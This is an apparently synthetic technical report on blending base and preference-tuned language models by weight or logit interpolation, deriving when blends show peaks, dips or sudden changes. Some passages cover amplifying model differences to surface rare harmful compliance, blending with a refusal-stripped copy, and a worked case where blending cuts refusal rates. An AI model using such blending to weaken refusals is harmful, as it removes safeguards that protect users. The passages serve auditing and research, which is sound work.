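# Unexpected behaviour when blending base and preference-tuned language models

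## What is blended and what counts as unexpected

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages and usually save a checkpoint after each one, which is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Checkpoints from the same line of training have the same architecture, so anyone with two of them can combine them by averaging the weights or by running both models and averaging their predictions. Researchers call this merging, interpolation or blending. Most blends behave like something in between their two parents, as one would expect. Some, though, score higher than both parents or lower than both, or switch from one behaviour to another when the proportions change slightly.

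### The training stages

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and produces the SFT checkpoint. For preference training, they collect two answers to each prompt, and a human rater or another model labels the better one. They then train the SFT checkpoint to favour the better kind of answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in two steps, first training a separate reward model to score answers, then using reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly, without a separate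 reward model.

Recent open models use DPO at different stages of training. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which apply it after SFT, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which applies it before a last round of reinforcement learning. The difference between a base model and the released chat model can therefore combine the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Isolating DPO requires the exact SFT checkpoint it started from and the checkpoint it produced, but such pairs are scarce. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such pairs and found that the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Gemma and Qwen families came only as final models. Many experiments instead blend the base model with the finished chat model, so their results cannot be attributed specifically to DPO.

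### The objective and the DPO loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, which is to earn reward without moving far from where training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The setting $\beta$ controls how heavily training penalises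 this divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert derives it by writing out the KL term and dividing through by $\beta$, after which the task is to match one particular distribution as closely as possible. The best choice is that distribution itself:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

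The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. If answer A earns one unit of reward more than answer B, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. This model is the optimum over all possible distributions, and a trained network only approximates it.

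Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. DPO gets around it. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of rewards matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss to minimise over the preference pairs. Call the model in training, with weights $\theta$, $\pi_\theta$, and write $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive when the answer is likelier than it was under the reference model. Then:

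$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The average is over all pairs in the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely.

### Three ways to blend

Take an earlier model with weights $\theta_0$, a later one with weights $\theta_1$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the later model. Weight interpolation makes one new model:

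$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The blended model takes no more compute to run than either parent. A common variant, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), moves between the parents' weights along an arc instead of a straight line so that the weights keep their overall size.

Logit interpolation leaves both models as they are and runs them side by side. Each produces a vector of logits, the raw scores for the possible next tokens, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. The blend averages the logits, samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats:

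$$p_\alpha(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\,h_0+\alpha\,h_1\big)$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the two logit vectors after the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$. An equivalent recipe is to multiply the two models' probabilities, raised to the powers $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and rescale. A plain mixture of probabilities averages after the softmax:

$$p_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,p_0+\alpha\,p_1$$

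Plain mixture, logit interpolation and weight interpolation are different operations. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the earlier model gives them 50% each, and the later one gives them 99% and 1%. At $\alpha=0.5$, the plain mixture gives the favoured token 74.5%, and logit interpolation gives it 90.9%. The result of weight interpolation can't be calculated from these probabilities, because the averaged weights act through every layer of the network.

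Extrapolation means setting $\alpha$ above 1, which exaggerates whatever training changed. It works for weights and logits but not for a plain mixture, where $\alpha=2$ would give the less likely token in the example a probability of −48%. Papers often write extrapolation as adding $c$ times the change to the later model, $\theta_1+c\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$. This equals $(1+c)\,\theta_1-c\,\theta_0$, so $\alpha=1+c$. Several papers use the symbol $\alpha$ for what is $c$ here. Zheng and colleagues extrapolate weights with $c$ from 0.1 to 0.5, or $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 1.5. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath amplify logits with $c$ of 0.3, 1 and 20, or $\alpha$ of 1.3, 2 and 21.

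### Why people blend

Some researchers blend models to recover what the base model lost in later training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) study calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model has a calibration error of 0.02, while the released chat model has an error of 0.53. Accuracy also falls, from 42.4% to 39.8%. Interpolating the two sets of weights recovers much of the lost calibration. They use "instruction tuning" for everything between the base model and the release, so these effects can't be attributed to a single stage of training.

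Others want to adjust the strength of preference training without retraining for each value of $\beta$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, interpolate logits between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model, and use the blend at $\alpha$ to approximate a model trained with $\beta/\alpha$. Their coefficient equals $\alpha$, and they also try values of 2, 5 and 10. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Blending the weights takes less time and memory, but Liu and colleagues found that it performs worse.

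Blending can also help show what a training run changed. Goodfire amplifies the difference between checkpoints so that a behaviour too rare to catch by ordinary sampling may become common. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) likewise amplifies logit differences between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) instead interpolate between the two models. They measure a harmful behaviour in blends that show it often, then project the trend to the model where it is rare.

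### The ordinary expectation

Both data and theory support the guess that a blend falls between its parents. Zheng and colleagues interpolated weights between SFT checkpoints and their DPO- or RLHF-trained successors and usually got reward scores between those of the parents. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2025) reports predictable and consistent changes across blends of models fine-tuned for different domains. In *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), the loss of small models trained to imitate larger ones changes smoothly along the line from base to post-trained weights.

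Mode connectivity is the theory that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights tend to lie in one broad region of low loss, so a path between them need not pass through high loss. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blended models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. They doubted that the theory would hold for these pairs because their weights differed far more than those of earlier successful merges, but the blends kept working.

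"In between" is a looser standard than "on the straight line". If $M(\alpha)$ is a measure's value for the blend at $\alpha$, the straight-line prediction is $(1-\alpha)M(0)+\alpha M(1)$. Departures from it are common and often unremarkable. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) interpolates between the released weights of a text classifier and a fine-tuned version, which score 72.9% and 92.6% accuracy respectively. The halfway model already has most of the gain and is 6.9 points above the line, but no blend scores below the released model and none, even with extrapolation, beats the fine-tuned one.

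A straight line between the parents' scores is sometimes the wrong thing to expect. Pernice and Aranguri blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy stripped of its tendency to refuse, and found that the logarithm of the compliance rate with harmful requests was roughly linear in $\alpha$ as long as the rate stayed below about 50%. If such a rate ran from 50% in one parent to 0.001% in the other, it would be about 0.2% halfway between them, where a straight line predicts 25%. The blend would then be more than a hundred times below the prediction but still between its parents. Switching between a raw and a logarithmic scale can change whether a curve is straight, but not whether a blend lies above or below both parents.

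### Four patterns

Four kinds of result get called unexpected:

- a peak, where some blend with $0<\alpha<1$ scores above both endpoints;
- a dip, where some blend scores below both;
- an abrupt change, where most of the movement happens over a narrow range of $\alpha$;
- a behaviour that neither endpoint shows in testing.

One pair of models can produce several of these patterns. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) interpolates the weights of two finished versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly ($\alpha=0$) and one that reasons at length first ($\alpha=1$). Neither is an earlier checkpoint of the other, so the experiment does not test DPO, but it shows the patterns clearly.

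| α | AIME 2025: solved at least once in 64 tries (%) | IFEval: mean score (%) | IFEval: tokens per answer | AIME 2025: answers with explicit reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 90.0 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 59.6 |
| 0.6 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 100.0 |
| 0.8 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 99.9 |

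On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the score peaks at $\alpha=0.8$, but the peak amounts to one extra problem. The dip on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, is much harder to attribute to chance because the score falls nearly 15 points below the worse parent. Wu and colleagues attribute the early drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer, since the blends write far more than either parent. Length cannot fully explain the dip, because the lowest score comes at $\alpha=0.5$, where answers are less than half as long as at 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the blends also go from almost never reasoning explicitly to always doing so. This change is abrupt but has no peak or dip, and there is no agreed threshold for how steep a curve must be to count as unexpected. Lan and colleagues describe similar jumps, which they call "phase changes", in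 Qwen3 pairs of the same kind.

Goodfire's post has a good example of a behaviour seen at neither endpoint, though it uses extrapolation, and reinforcement learning instead of preference training. The small open model OLMo 2 1B refused one mildly harmful prompt in all 50,000 samples before reinforcement learning, and again in all 50,000 after 5% of that training. With amplified logits from these two checkpoints, at $\alpha=21$, the model complied about once in 25 samples. Zero cases in 50,000 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 6 in 100,000, so amplification may have increased a behaviour that was already present. The fully trained model complied about once in 100 samples.

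These reports do not describe a single named phenomenon. The closest thing to a name comes from image recognition, in *BUMP* by Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026). They trained 100 small classifiers separately, paired them, reordered the neurons of one in each pair to match the other, and interpolated the weights. In networks 16 times the standard width, a blend with a tenth of the other model beat the nearer parent by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gains were smaller at 32 times the width. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no such gain. They also found similar bumps in plots from earlier papers that had barely mentioned them.

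Their measures need care with language models, however. They count a blend as a bump if it beats the nearer endpoint, and they measure dips by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the endpoints. Both measures make sense when the endpoints are about equally good. When training has made one endpoint much better, even a perfectly straight line counts as having both a bump and a dip, because every blend near the worse model beats that model, and the worse model's loss is above the average.

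Terms for unexpected results vary between language-model papers. Hu and colleagues describe "sweet spots", such as a Llama-3.1-8B blend at $\alpha=0.7$ that scores 33.0% on the science test GPQA, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the chat model. They say they have no formal theory of why such blends beat both parents.

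## What the mathematics of blended outputs predicts

Logit interpolation is easier to analyse than weight interpolation because the blended probabilities follow directly from those of the parents. The mathematics gives good reason to expect smooth behaviour, but it can also produce peaks, dips and abrupt changes, even with only three possible tokens. Results marked "derived here" come from short calculations using the formulas, not from a paper.

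### Changing the penalty after training

The method of Liu and colleagues, in which the blend at $\alpha$ stands in for a model trained with penalty $\beta/\alpha$, rests on an exact result. At $\alpha=0.5$ the penalty is twice as strong as in the original training, and at $\alpha=2$ half as strong. Write $\pi^*_\beta$ for the optimal model at penalty $\beta$. Its formula, with $\beta/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, is

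$$\pi^*_{\beta/\alpha}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^{\alpha}$$

The term in square brackets equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, by the same rearrangement that DPO uses. Substituting this brings in a factor of $Z(x)^\alpha$. It is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

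$$\pi^*_{\beta/\alpha}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi^*_\beta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The logarithm of this is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities for each whole answer, plus a constant. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the method also works for DPO.

A small example confirms the formula. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each, and A earns one more unit of reward than B. The optimum at $\beta=1$ gives A 73.1%, or odds of 2.72 to 1. Blending at $\alpha=0.5$ takes the square root of those odds, 1.65 to 1, so A gets 62.2%, the same as when the problem is solved directly at $\beta=2$.

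This holds only if the earlier model in the blend is the reference model. With the base model instead, the blend is still the optimum of a similar problem, but the penalty measures distance from the base model and the reward includes everything SFT changed (derived here). A blend at $\alpha=0.5$ therefore weakens SFT as well as preference training.

### When the tuned model is not the optimum

The derivation assumes that training found the exact optimum, which no real training run does. The formula still applies, because Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that any language model is optimal for some reward, though possibly a very irregular one. For whole answers, if the reward for any tuned model $\pi$ is defined as $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the optimum formula returns $\pi$ itself.

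A whole-answer blend is therefore always the exact optimum at penalty $\beta/\alpha$ for the implicit reward $\hat r$, which may not be the reward the developer intended. If training accidentally made a stray phrase more likely, $\alpha=2$ doubles that phrase's log-ratio, as it does every other log-ratio. Retraining at half the penalty might not have produced the phrase at all.

The average implicit reward can't peak or dip under whole-answer blending. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\rho$ from the DPO loss, and the slope of the average of $\rho$ as $\alpha$ increases equals the variance of $\rho$ under the blend (derived here from a standard property of such distributions). A variance is never negative, so the average never falls. If a reward model's scores peak at some blend, either those scores differ from the implicit reward or the blend is not a true whole-answer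 blend.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The realignment formula can't be computed exactly in practice, because its denominator is as impossible to compute as $Z(x)$. Liu and colleagues approximate it with logit interpolation, which blends the models one token at a time. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation as a target for training a new model.

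To find the error in this, let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, $a$ a possible next token, and $X=\exp(r/\beta)$ the factor by which the reward multiplies the probability of a finished answer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the exact probability of an unfinished answer under the optimum. It is proportional to its reference probability times the average of $X$ over the ways the reference model might finish it. The two kinds of blend therefore give token $a$ these weights (derived here):

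$$\text{whole-answer: }\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[X^{\alpha}\mid s,a\big]\qquad\qquad\text{per-token: }\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid s,a]\big)^{\alpha}$$

The first averages the powers, while the second, the per-token blend, takes the power of the average. They agree at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, and whenever all continuations of a token have the same reward. The per-token blend gives too much weight to tokens whose continuations vary in reward when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and too little when $\alpha$ is above 1.

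In an example also derived here, the reference model starts its answer with A or B, each with 50% probability. A has only one possible ending, with $X=1$. B has two equally likely endings, a good one with $X=1.98$ and a bad one with $X=0.02$. The average of $X$ after B is also 1, so the tuned model still starts with B half the time, but it then produces the good ending 99% of the time.

| α | Starts with B, whole-answer blend | Starts with B, per-token blend |
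|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 50% |

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the true optimum always gives the best answer, which starts with B. The per-token blend still chooses A half the time however large $\alpha$ becomes, because the two models give the first token the same probabilities, leaving no difference to amplify. The error at $\alpha=2$ is more than twice the error at $\alpha=0.5$. This fits a summarisation experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the gap between blended and retrained models widened as $\alpha$ rose.

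The problem can also be explained in terms of the value of an unfinished answer, meaning the reward still to come minus the penalty for getting it. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the standard result that, at the optimum, a token's log-ratio times $\beta$ equals the change in value from choosing that token. But the value is a kind of average over continuations, and it depends on $\beta$. With a weaker penalty, a model can steer more reliably towards good endings, so the value of a risky opening rises. A per-token blend rescales the values from the original $\beta$ but cannot recompute them for the new one.

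The same gap exists with a single model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that raising each token's probability to a power is different from raising the whole answer's probability to that power. Suppose two openings are equally likely, and the first leads to one answer while the second splits evenly among four. Squaring token by token leaves the openings at 50% each. Squaring whole answers gives $0.5^2=0.25$ against $4\times0.125^2=0.0625$, or 80% against 20% after normalizing. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) give a general formula for this gap, which depends on how widely each token's continuations spread. They conclude that low-compute token-by-token methods cannot reproduce the whole-answer version without information about what comes later. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two versions coincide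 at the last token, because nothing is left to continue.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives an example of how large the error can get with real text. Chan, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small older model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to look for people who fit both. They scored 200 completions by the per-token product and by the whole-string product, and compared both sets of scores with those from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author directly. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the per-token product, which is not distinguishable from zero. The per-token product overrated vague completions such as "a great guy.", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, and it underrated "Carl Sagan."

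This example uses one pair of prompts whose likely answers barely overlap. An SFT checkpoint and its preference-tuned successor usually agree much more, so the error is probably smaller for them. The example is still a reason to check a logit blend before using it in place of a retrained model.

### Why a fixed text cannot dip

Whatever its faults as an approximation, logit interpolation comes with a guarantee of its own. Fix the text so far and consider one possible next token $v$. Its log-probability in the blend is

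$$\log p_\alpha(v)=(1-\alpha)\log p_0(v)+\alpha\log p_1(v)-\log N(\alpha),\qquad N(\alpha)=\sum_u p_0(u)^{1-\alpha}\,p_1(u)^{\alpha}$$

The first two terms form a straight line in $\alpha$, so any curvature comes from $\log N(\alpha)$. Let $d(u)=\log p_1(u)-\log p_0(u)$ be the log-ratio of a token, so that $N(\alpha)=\sum_u p_0(u)\,e^{\alpha d(u)}$. Differentiating $\log N$ once gives the average of $d$ under the blend. Differentiating again gives the average of $d^2$ minus the square of the average:

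$$\frac{\mathrm{d}^2}{\mathrm{d}\alpha^2}\log N(\alpha)=\mathrm{Var}_{p_\alpha}(d)\;\ge\;0$$

So $\log N$ is convex, and subtracting it makes $\log p_\alpha(v)$ concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards and never sags below a line between two of its points. Both $N(0)$ and $N(1)$ equal 1, so $\log N$ is zero at the endpoints and zero or less between them. For $0\le\alpha\le1$ this gives

$$\log p_\alpha(v)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\log p_0(v)+\alpha\log p_1(v)\;\ge\;\min\big(\log p_0(v),\,\log p_1(v)\big)$$

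Parts of this result are well known in the study of forecasting, where logit interpolation is called logarithmic pooling. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that the pooled log-probability of each outcome is concave in the weights. They also prove that it exceeds the weighted average of the individual forecasts' log-probabilities by the same amount for every outcome, here $-\log N(\alpha)$, and that this amount is positive unless the forecasts are identical. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) uses Hölder's inequality to show that this amount, averaged over cases, is never negative.

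This report derives the extension to longer texts. The log-probability of a fixed string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every term is concave in $\alpha$, so the sum is too. A fixed string is therefore at least as likely under a logit blend as under whichever parent model gives it the lower probability.

Blending logits also can't raise the average loss on a fixed set of texts above the straight-line prediction, although averaging weights can. If a logit blend has a higher loss than both parents on the same texts, something is wrong with the code or the inputs.

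### How a peak arises

The formula sets a lower bound on each token's probability in the blend, but it does not cap that probability at the higher of the two models' values. If both models give a token the same probability, the straight-line part is flat and the bonus makes the token more likely in every blend between them. The increase is by a factor of $1/N(\alpha)$, provided the models give different probabilities to some other tokens (derived here).

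If three possible tokens have probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) in the earlier model and (0.01, 0.39, 0.60) in the later one, the blend at $\alpha=0.5$ takes the geometric mean for each token. This is $\sqrt{0.60\times0.01}=0.077$ for each outer token and 0.39 for the middle one. Dividing by their sum, 0.545, gives the middle token 71.6% and each outer token 14.2%. A plain mixture of the same models leaves the middle token at 39% and gives the others 30.5% each.

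If the middle token is the correct answer to a question, sampling from the blend gives the right answer 72% of the time, compared with at most 39% for either parent. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, both parents are always wrong, but the blend is always right from about $\alpha=0.11$ to $\alpha=0.89$. Accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the start of that range and drops back to 0% at the end. The same six probabilities thus produce a peak, an abrupt change and a behaviour that neither parent shows, without any mistake in the experiment (derived here).

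Meanwhile, the implicit reward rises steadily. If each token is a complete answer, the average log-ratio goes from −2.42 at $\alpha=0$, through zero at the midpoint, to 2.42 at $\alpha=1$. The correct answer is the middle token, whose reward lies between those of the other two. A blend close to the earlier model gives the most probability to the first token, and one close to the later model gives the most to the third. The middle token's probability peaks where the average log-ratio equals its own.

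Chan and colleagues describe products as consensus-seeking, because they concentrate on outputs that are plausible under all the models, while plain mixtures keep any output that has high probability under at least one. Using a product helps when the models make different mistakes but share a good second choice. If that second choice were a common misconception, the product would make it more frequent.

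The example is also extreme, since the later model makes one token 60 times less likely and another 60 times more likely. With milder probabilities of (0.50, 0.39, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.39, 0.50), the middle token reaches only 45.4%. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so a peak is visible only if many of them have this pattern. The arithmetic shows that preference training could produce such peaks, but that depends on whether it replaces one mistake with another while leaving the right answer's probability about the same.

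### How a dip arises

The rate of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of many different texts, and the floor applies only to each text separately. Suppose a model can reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" or "No", which are refusals, or with "Sure", after which it complies. The earlier model gives these three replies probabilities of 0.49, 0.01 and 0.50, and the later model gives them 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. Both models refuse half the time, but usually in different words.

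At the midpoint, each refusal has weight $\sqrt{0.49\times0.01}=0.07$ and compliance has weight 0.50, for a total of 0.64. The blend therefore refuses in $0.14/0.64=21.9\%$ of cases and complies in 78.1% (derived here). Each refusal gets 10.9%, which is between its values of 1% and 49% in the parents, so the floor holds. But the two refusals together get less than half of the 50% that either parent, or a plain mixture of the parents, would give them.

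The refusal rate falls because the two models word their refusals differently. Blending lowers the probability of each response on which the models disagree, relative to the one on which they agree. If the models instead shared a single refusal but favoured different wordings of compliance, the refusal rate would rise to 78.1%. Smaller differences in wording have smaller effects. If one model gave the two refusals probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 and the other model gave them the reverse, the blend would refuse 44.4% of the time.

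It also matters where in the answer the two models' refusals diverge (derived here). Suppose both refusals begin with "I", which one model follows with "can't" and the other with "won't", and the overall probabilities are the same as in the first example. Both models then give "I" a probability of exactly 50% as the first token, and so does a per-token blend. The answer is a refusal whichever word follows, so the refusal rate stays at 50%. A whole-answer blend would still refuse only 21.9% of the time, because it compares complete answers. A dip in refusals under logit interpolation is therefore more likely when the parents' refusals already differ at the first word. A researcher who sees such a dip can compare the two models' opening words before concluding that blending damaged whatever makes them refuse.

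### Beyond the tuned model

Above $\alpha=1$ the guarantee reverses. Since $\log N$ is convex and equals zero at both 0 and 1, it is zero or more outside that range, so the bonus becomes a deduction. Every token's log-probability lies on or below the straight line through its two endpoint values, and can fall below the lower one (derived here). In the three-token peak example, the middle token has 39% in both models. At $\alpha=2$ its unnormalised weight is still 0.39, but the third token's is $0.60^2/0.01=36$, which leaves the middle token with 1.1%.

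Extrapolation can also greatly raise the probability of tokens that are negligible in both models. It multiplies each token's probability in the later model by $(p_1/p_0)^c$, where $c=\alpha-1$, before rescaling. This factor depends only on the ratio, which can be huge even when both probabilities are tiny. At $\alpha=21$, the largest setting in Goodfire's experiments, a token that training made 50% more likely gains a factor of about 3,300 over one whose probability training left unchanged.

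In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) generate text by picking tokens with the largest log-ratio between a large model and a small one. The two models differ in size, not in preference training. In one example, where the correct continuation was "1961", the token with the highest log-ratio was "NetMessage". Its probability was about $3\times10^{-9}$ in the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ in the small one, a ratio of 37,500.

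Their method uses only the ratio, but the same numbers can be used to estimate what ordinary logit extrapolation could do. If we assume for simplicity that the models agree about all other tokens, "NetMessage" would have a probability of 0.01% at $\alpha=2$, 2% at $\alpha=2.5$ and 81% at $\alpha=3$ (derived here). Someone increasing $\alpha$ in steps would see normal text and then sudden nonsense. The original difference between the models, about three parts in a billion, would be practically impossible to notice by sampling from either.

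Answer length can also grow rapidly. Suppose two models each have a constant chance of stopping after each token, with the earlier one averaging 100 tokens before it stops and the later one 300. Each model's average length equals its odds of continuing, and logit blending combines odds geometrically. The midpoint blend therefore averages $\sqrt{100\times300}\approx173$ tokens, compared with 200 on a straight line. At $\alpha=2$, the blend averages $300^2/100=900$ tokens, compared with 500 on a straight line (derived here).

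The whole-answer version does even worse at $\alpha=2$, where it has no optimum unless answer length is limited. Each additional token multiplies an answer's total weight by about 1.003, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in image generators that remove noise in steps. Blending two bell curves there takes a weighted average of the inverses of their variances. When $\alpha$ is above 1, one weight is negative, and the result may not be a valid distribution. A per-token blend of language models avoids this problem because the sum over a finite vocabulary is always finite.

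Li and colleagues exclude absurd tokens by allowing only those whose probability in the large model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. This rules out "NetMessage". *LoopCD* (2026) adopts the same rule for the same reason. This cut-off stops extrapolation from promoting tokens that are very unlikely under the later model, but it doesn't restore the floor. In the three-token example, the middle token easily passes the cut-off and still drops from 39% to 1.1%.

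## How DPO changes the probabilities of answers

How a blend behaves depends on which probabilities differ between the models being blended. DPO often makes preferred answers less likely, and much of the probability they lose goes to answers that raters never compared. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, each with different implications for blends. The experiments in this section compare models before and after DPO, or at several points during training. None of them blends models, so the predictions for blends are this report's own inferences. These predictions are for logit blends, and apply to weight blends only to the extent that the logits change at a steady rate as the weights move from one model's values to the other's.

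### The loss depends only on a gap

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer to some prompt a probability of 10%, the rejected answer 10%, and all other answers a combined 80%. The table shows two models that DPO could produce from it, and the results of blending each with the reference model (derived here).

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 10% | 5% | 50% |
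| Rejected answer | 10% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| All other answers | 80% | 94.95% | 49.5% |
| Preferred answer in the blend at α = 0.5 | – | 7.4% | 25.5% |
| Preferred answer in the blend at α = 2 | – | 2.2% | 89.1% |
| All other answers in the blend at α = 2 | – | 97.8% | 10.9% |

In both models the preferred answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the gap between their log-ratios is $\log 100\approx4.6$. The DPO loss on this pair is therefore the same for both, falling from 0.693 to 0.489 at $\beta=0.1$. Yet model A gives the preferred answer half its original probability, and model B gives it five times as much, a difference that the loss doesn't show but extrapolation makes obvious.

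The calculation treats all the other answers as one. If some of them gain more than others, their total share at $\alpha=2$ will be higher than the table shows, because extrapolation most increases the answers that gained most.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases like model A, where the loss and the average log-probability of preferred answers both fall. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

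Their simplest experiments used one-word replies to statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They gave three small models some SFT on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and averaged the results over ten such runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely, so the meaning of the reply barely changed. Each run started from its own SFT checkpoint, so DPO alone caused these changes.

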